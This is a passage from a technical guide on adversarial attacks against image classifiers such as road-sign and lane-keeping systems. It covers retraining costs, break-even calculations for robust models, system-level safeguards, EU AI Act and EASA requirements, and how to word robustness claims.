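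We can learn little from the PGD result about attacks through a camera. The researchers inserted the changes into the software after the camera had taken each picture, which assumes that the attacker already controls the car's computer. They allowed changes of up to about 57 on the 0–255 scale, several times the usual limit. Each search started from random noise of up to that size and took ten steps of about 0.6, so most of the change was noise. The search also ran on the car's computer and cut the frame rate by 68.5%, so some of the steering error may have come from the delay.

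In another test, the researchers projected false lane lines onto the track. The camera did pick these up, and they changed the steering command by an average of 0.27 without slowing the computer. But the lines were plainly visible and looked like real markings, so a human driver might have followed them too.

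## Deciding what to fix and what to claim

An engineer who has found adversarial inputs can retrain the classifier, change the system around it, or accept the risk. Retraining is the most direct remedy, but it usually makes the classifier less accurate on ordinary inputs, so it is worthwhile only if attacks are frequent or damaging enough.

### Sorting the errors

The engineer first runs each adversarial input on the deployed program and checks that its new label is wrong. Grouping the remaining inputs by likely cause then helps the engineer judge how much needs fixing. Their number is a poor guide because a search can produce thousands of adversarial inputs from a single weakness.

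Suppose tests of the road-sign classifier from the section on failure rates reveal two problems. Computed changes of up to 8/255 flip the labels of many signs photographed in daylight, and the classifier misreads 5% of signs in glare without any deliberate change. The first problem matters only if someone might attack the car, because without an attack the classifier misreads only one daylight sign in 100,000. Glare causes over four-fifths of the expected failures. Adversarial training might help with the first problem, but there is little reason to expect it to help with the second.

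### What retraining achieves and costs

*Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, a 2024 concept paper from the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA), suggests adding adversarial inputs to the training data. Adversarial training does this continuously and has raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from about zero to about 75%.

Further gains have been hard to achieve. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government research centre, reports that even with increasing computing power, the best techniques cannot solve the CIFAR-10 problem. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025) warns that another decade of research may bring no meaningful progress.

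The loss of accuracy is large on current models. In Bunzel's comparison, the most robust CIFAR-10 model was 5.9 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than the best ordinary classifier. The gap was 12.2 points on ImageNet and 21 points on CIFAR-100. The models also differ in size and training data, so adversarial training may not account for the whole gap. To measure how much accuracy adversarial training loses in a particular product, an engineer would have to train the same network with and without it.

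After retraining a network, the engineer also has to repeat the search for adversarial inputs, because the new network may label all the old ones correctly and still mislabel others nearby. Any proofs about the old network no longer apply. Accuracy on ordinary inputs needs checking too, because retraining can reduce it sharply, as it did for the house-number classifiers.

### When a robust model pays

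Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, compare the cost of errors with and without a robust model. Their calculation uses these quantities:

- A is the ordinary model's accuracy.
- z is the accuracy lost by switching to the robust model.
- p is the attack rate.
- cₙ is the cost of an ordinary error, and cₐ is the cost of an error that an attacker causes.

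They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds. Its expected cost per input is therefore

cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp

The robust model makes errors at the rate 1 − A + z, on attacked and ordinary inputs alike, so its expected cost is

cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + cₐp(1 − A + z)

Subtracting one from the other shows that the robust model is cheaper when

cₐp(A − z) > cₙ(1 − p)z

The left side is the saving from attacks that no longer succeed, and the right side is the cost of the extra ordinary errors. Solving for z gives

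z < A × p × cₐ / (cₙ(1 − p) + cₐp)

If the two kinds of error are equally harmful, this simplifies to z < A × p. If the ordinary model's accuracy (A) is 95% and the attack rate (p) is 1%, the accuracy lost by using the robust model (z) must be less than 0.95 percentage points, so the robust model must be more than 94.05% accurate. At exactly 94.05%, each model would make 59,500 errors in a million inputs. The ordinary model would misclassify 49,500 of the unattacked inputs and all 10,000 attacked ones, while the robust model would misclassify 5.95% of all inputs.

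Errors caused by attackers and ordinary errors often don't cost the same. Raff and colleagues give the example of a bank whose classifier wrongly approves a loan. An ordinary borrower may return the money or a court may recover it, but a fraudster may already have moved it abroad. The table shows how accurate a robust model must be to be worth using in place of an ordinary model that is 95% accurate.

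| Attack rate | Attack costs the same as an ordinary error | 10 times as much | 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94.05% | 86.28% | 47.26% |
| 0.1% | 94.91% | 94.06% | 86.36% |
| 0.01% | 94.99% | 94.91% | 94.06% |

At low attack rates, multiplying the cost of an attack by ten has almost the same effect as multiplying the attack rate by ten. The 47.26% means that attacks on the ordinary model would be so expensive that even a robust model that is wrong about half the time would cost less. That doesn't make such a model acceptable, and the operator should look for another safeguard.

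### How the assumptions affect the result

Current robust models are much less accurate under attack than on ordinary inputs, so the rule is too favourable to them. If R is the model's robust accuracy, the saving from stopped attacks is cₐpR, and the robust model pays only if the attack rate is above

cₙz / (cₙz + cₐR)

The table applies this to the leading RobustBench models, with z as the gap in accuracy between each one and the best ordinary classifier.

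| Images and limit on changes | Accuracy lost (points) | Robust accuracy | Break-even attack rate, equal costs | Break-even attack rate, attacks cost 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 5.9 | 75.28% | 7.3% | 0.08% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean length 0.5 | 4.0 | 87.28% | 4.4% | 0.05% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel | 21.0 | 44.78% | 31.9% | 0.47% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel | 12.2 | 62.12% | 16.4% | 0.20% |

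If an attack and an ordinary error do equal harm, these break-even rates are far above the rate researchers found on Chinese social platforms, where one image in 1,000 had been altered to evade filters. If an attack did 100 times as much harm as an ordinary error, that rate would be just high enough to justify either CIFAR-10 model. But those attackers made large, visible changes, and a model trained to resist small changes might not stop them. The calculation should count only attacks within the robust model's perturbation budget, and nobody has measured how often those occur in any deployed system.

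Attacks on an ordinary model may also fail. Raff and colleagues cite experiments in which attackers with incomplete knowledge of a model succeeded at most 33% of the time. If the ordinary model got 33% of attacked inputs wrong, the robust model in the original example could lose at most 0.28 points of accuracy instead of 0.95.

The rule can also err in the other direction because it uses the same attack rate for both models. Attackers may send more inputs to a model that is easy to fool, and a robust model might discourage them. Adversarial training can also improve accuracy on unaltered inputs, as Goodfellow reported for one network. In that case z is negative, and the robust model makes fewer errors of both kinds.

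The rule also leaves out the cost of training. With equal error costs c, the robust model saves c(Ap − z) per input on average. If z is 0.5 points in the original example, it makes 4,500 fewer errors per million inputs. Raff and colleagues put the cost of training an ordinary model at $40 to $100,000 and say that robust training can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation. If the ordinary model costs $40,000 to train, robust training takes 100 times the computation, and each error costs $1, the robust model would need about 880 million inputs to repay the extra cost. Training with ten-step PGD, a simpler method, needs about 11 gradient calculations for each one in ordinary training, which would reduce the figure to about 89 million inputs.

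### Changing the system instead

**Restricting use.** EASA recommends finding the conditions where errors are concentrated and considering limits on use there. If the road-sign system handed control to the driver in glare, its failure rate on the remaining signs would fall from 6 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000. The system would have to recognise glare to do this, and if it missed a tenth of such cases, the rate would be 1.5 in 10,000. The restriction would not protect against an attacker who altered a sign in daylight.

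Restrictions can also limit who sends inputs. Raff and colleagues suggest requiring a credit card or a security key before a user can query a model, and adding hand-written rules that are hard to satisfy dishonestly. In one of their cases, fraudsters obtained $77 million by using stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past the face recognition that a Chinese government tax system used to approve invoices. Raff and colleagues argue that in-person registration and a cryptographic key would have been a better defence than a more robust face classifier.

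A second source of information, such as a digital map, can catch signs that a camera misses. Suppose the camera misses 5% of signs in glare and the map lacks 2%. Both miss 0.1% of signs if their errors are independent, and 2% if the errors overlap as much as possible. EASA therefore tells developers to check that supposedly independent components have uncorrelated errors. Two networks that use the same camera provide weak redundancy, because adversarial inputs made for one network often fool another. A map is less likely to share the camera's errors, but a car that stops whenever either source reports a stop sign will also make more unnecessary stops.

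People can usually still read an image after a small computed change has made a network misclassify it, so a human reviewer could correct the error if they saw it in time. But reviewers who see only the cases the system is uncertain about, as with the phishing detector described earlier, would miss an attack that produced a confident wrong answer. EASA (2026) told a conference of aviation authorities that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, because operators may trust a system too much or too little. The person needs training, a suitable alert and a practical way to take over.

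In a 2024 paper, EASA recommends recording the data needed to check during operation that design assumptions still hold, and setting target values and thresholds in advance. In the road-sign example, glare should affect about 100 of every 10,000 signs. If the signs come from separate journeys, the count would rarely exceed 130 by chance, so a higher count would be a good reason to recalculate the failure rate. Such monitoring can reveal a change in the weather or the routes, but not a single altered sign.

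Raff and colleagues recommend that people check a random sample of predictions, whether or not anyone expects an attack. They say this puts a probable upper limit on the attack rate, but it limits only the rate of successful attacks, and the limit can't be lower than the total error rate. If people check 3,000 predictions and find 150 errors, successful attacks could make up as much as 6% of inputs, because an error caused by an invisible change looks like any other error. If they find no errors, the limit drops to 0.1%.

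**Accepting the risk.** Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should not build robust models now. They make exceptions for governments and their suppliers, for banks and other targets that offer attackers a high reward, and for companies whose models form part of other companies' products. A robust model is also worth considering when attackers can take the product apart, as researchers did with Cylance's antivirus program when they found text that made malicious files look harmless. A company that accepts the risk should still review its decision regularly, since Raff and colleagues expect adversarial inputs to become the easiest method of attack as other security improves.

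### What the law and standards require

*Article 15* of the EU's AI Act separates accidental errors from attacks. It requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. It calls this resilience robustness and suggests backup systems and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve it. A separate paragraph on cybersecurity covers adversarial examples, which it defines as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". This definition depends on intent and includes large changes as well as small ones.

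The article requires measures "where appropriate" to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks, so adversarial training is only one possible way to comply. It sets no perturbation budget or minimum robust accuracy. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it.

The word "robustness" can cause confusion because machine-learning researchers often use it to mean resistance to adversarial inputs. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) analyses the Act's provisions on both subjects to help connect its legal terms with machine-learning research.

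These requirements do not apply yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in regulated products. The rules were delayed partly because the European standards bodies missed two deadlines for the supporting standards. A company that follows these standards is legally presumed to comply with the corresponding requirements. By October 2026 only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, was ready. A draft cybersecurity standard, *prEN 18282*, covers adversarial examples in almost the same words as Article 15.

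EASA's 2024 paper treats adversarial inputs as both a safety and a security matter. Its safety objectives include testing a trained model in adverse conditions, including snow, fog, inputs from outside the intended conditions and "adversarial" test cases. EASA considers formal methods promising, but they seem limited to local evaluations. The security objectives require developers to identify threats such as evasion by small input changes, choose protections and verify that they work. EASA warns that protection may weaken faster than in conventional aviation technology, so systems should fail safely under unforeseen attacks.

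The paper also covers how the deployed program can differ from the model. Developers should check that the model still has its required properties after conversion or optimisation, and assess any differences between the training and deployment hardware.

EASA describes this concept paper as a first set of objectives, not definitive guidance. EASA's rulemaking plan, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, starts from it. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications in response to the part of the AI Act that contains Article 15. EASA (2026) also proposed a new issue of the concept paper, open for comment until August 2026, that extends the guidance to more autonomous systems.

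ISO/IEC 24029 covers how to assess the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 (2021) gives an overview of methods, and Part 2 (2023) covers the use of formal methods. The standard is a guide to measurement, so engineers can use its methods in either a safety or a security argument. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers the safety of road vehicles that use AI, and ISO/SAE 21434 covers vehicle cybersecurity engineering. An altered stop sign is relevant to both, so a manufacturer with separate safety and security teams needs to make sure that at least one of them analyses it.

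### Wording the claims

A claim should identify the version of the program, the inputs, the allowed changes and any assumptions about use. The table gives examples of claims that different kinds of evidence can and cannot support.

| Evidence | Supported claim | Unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|
| A search | AutoAttack found no flipping change of up to 8/255 per pixel for 700 of 1,000 test images. | The classifier is robust on 70% of images. |
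| A coverage measure | The tests include every pair of the listed weather, light and road conditions. | The tests have found most of the faults. |
| A proof about the model | For 600 of 1,000 test images, the model gives the right label under every change of up to 2/255 per pixel. | The deployed program resists attacks on 60% of new images. |
| Random noise | With 3 million independent noisy copies of one image and no errors, the error rate for that image and noise is below one in a million, with 95% confidence. | No small change can flip the label. |
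| Tests weighted by expected use | With the recorded shares of daylight, dusk and glare, the classifier should misread about 6 signs in 10,000. | The car will make a dangerous mistake at 6 signs in 10,000. |
| An audit for attacks | People found no phishing in 3,000 randomly chosen pages that the detector had passed, so less than 0.1% of passed pages are phishing, with 95% confidence. | Nobody is trying to evade the detector. |
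| Tests of the whole system | The car stopped in all ten independent simulated runs with an altered sign, so its failure rate in that simulation is below 26%, with 95% confidence. | Altered signs cannot make the car miss a stop. |

A fuller claim for the road-sign system might combine several kinds of evidence:

"Version 4.2, on the listed hardware and software, should misread about 1 in 10,000 of the signs it handles. This estimate assumes that the mix of daylight and dusk matches our recordings and that the system hands control to the driver whenever there is glare. It excludes attacks. AutoAttack changed the predicted labels of 300 of 1,000 daylight signs by altering each pixel by up to 8/255. We have not measured how often attackers alter signs. We accept this risk for speed-limit signs, which the car also checks against a map, but not for temporary signs, which aren't on the map, so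 the driver must confirm those. We will review this claim after any retraining or change of hardware, or if glare affects more than 130 of 10,000 signs."
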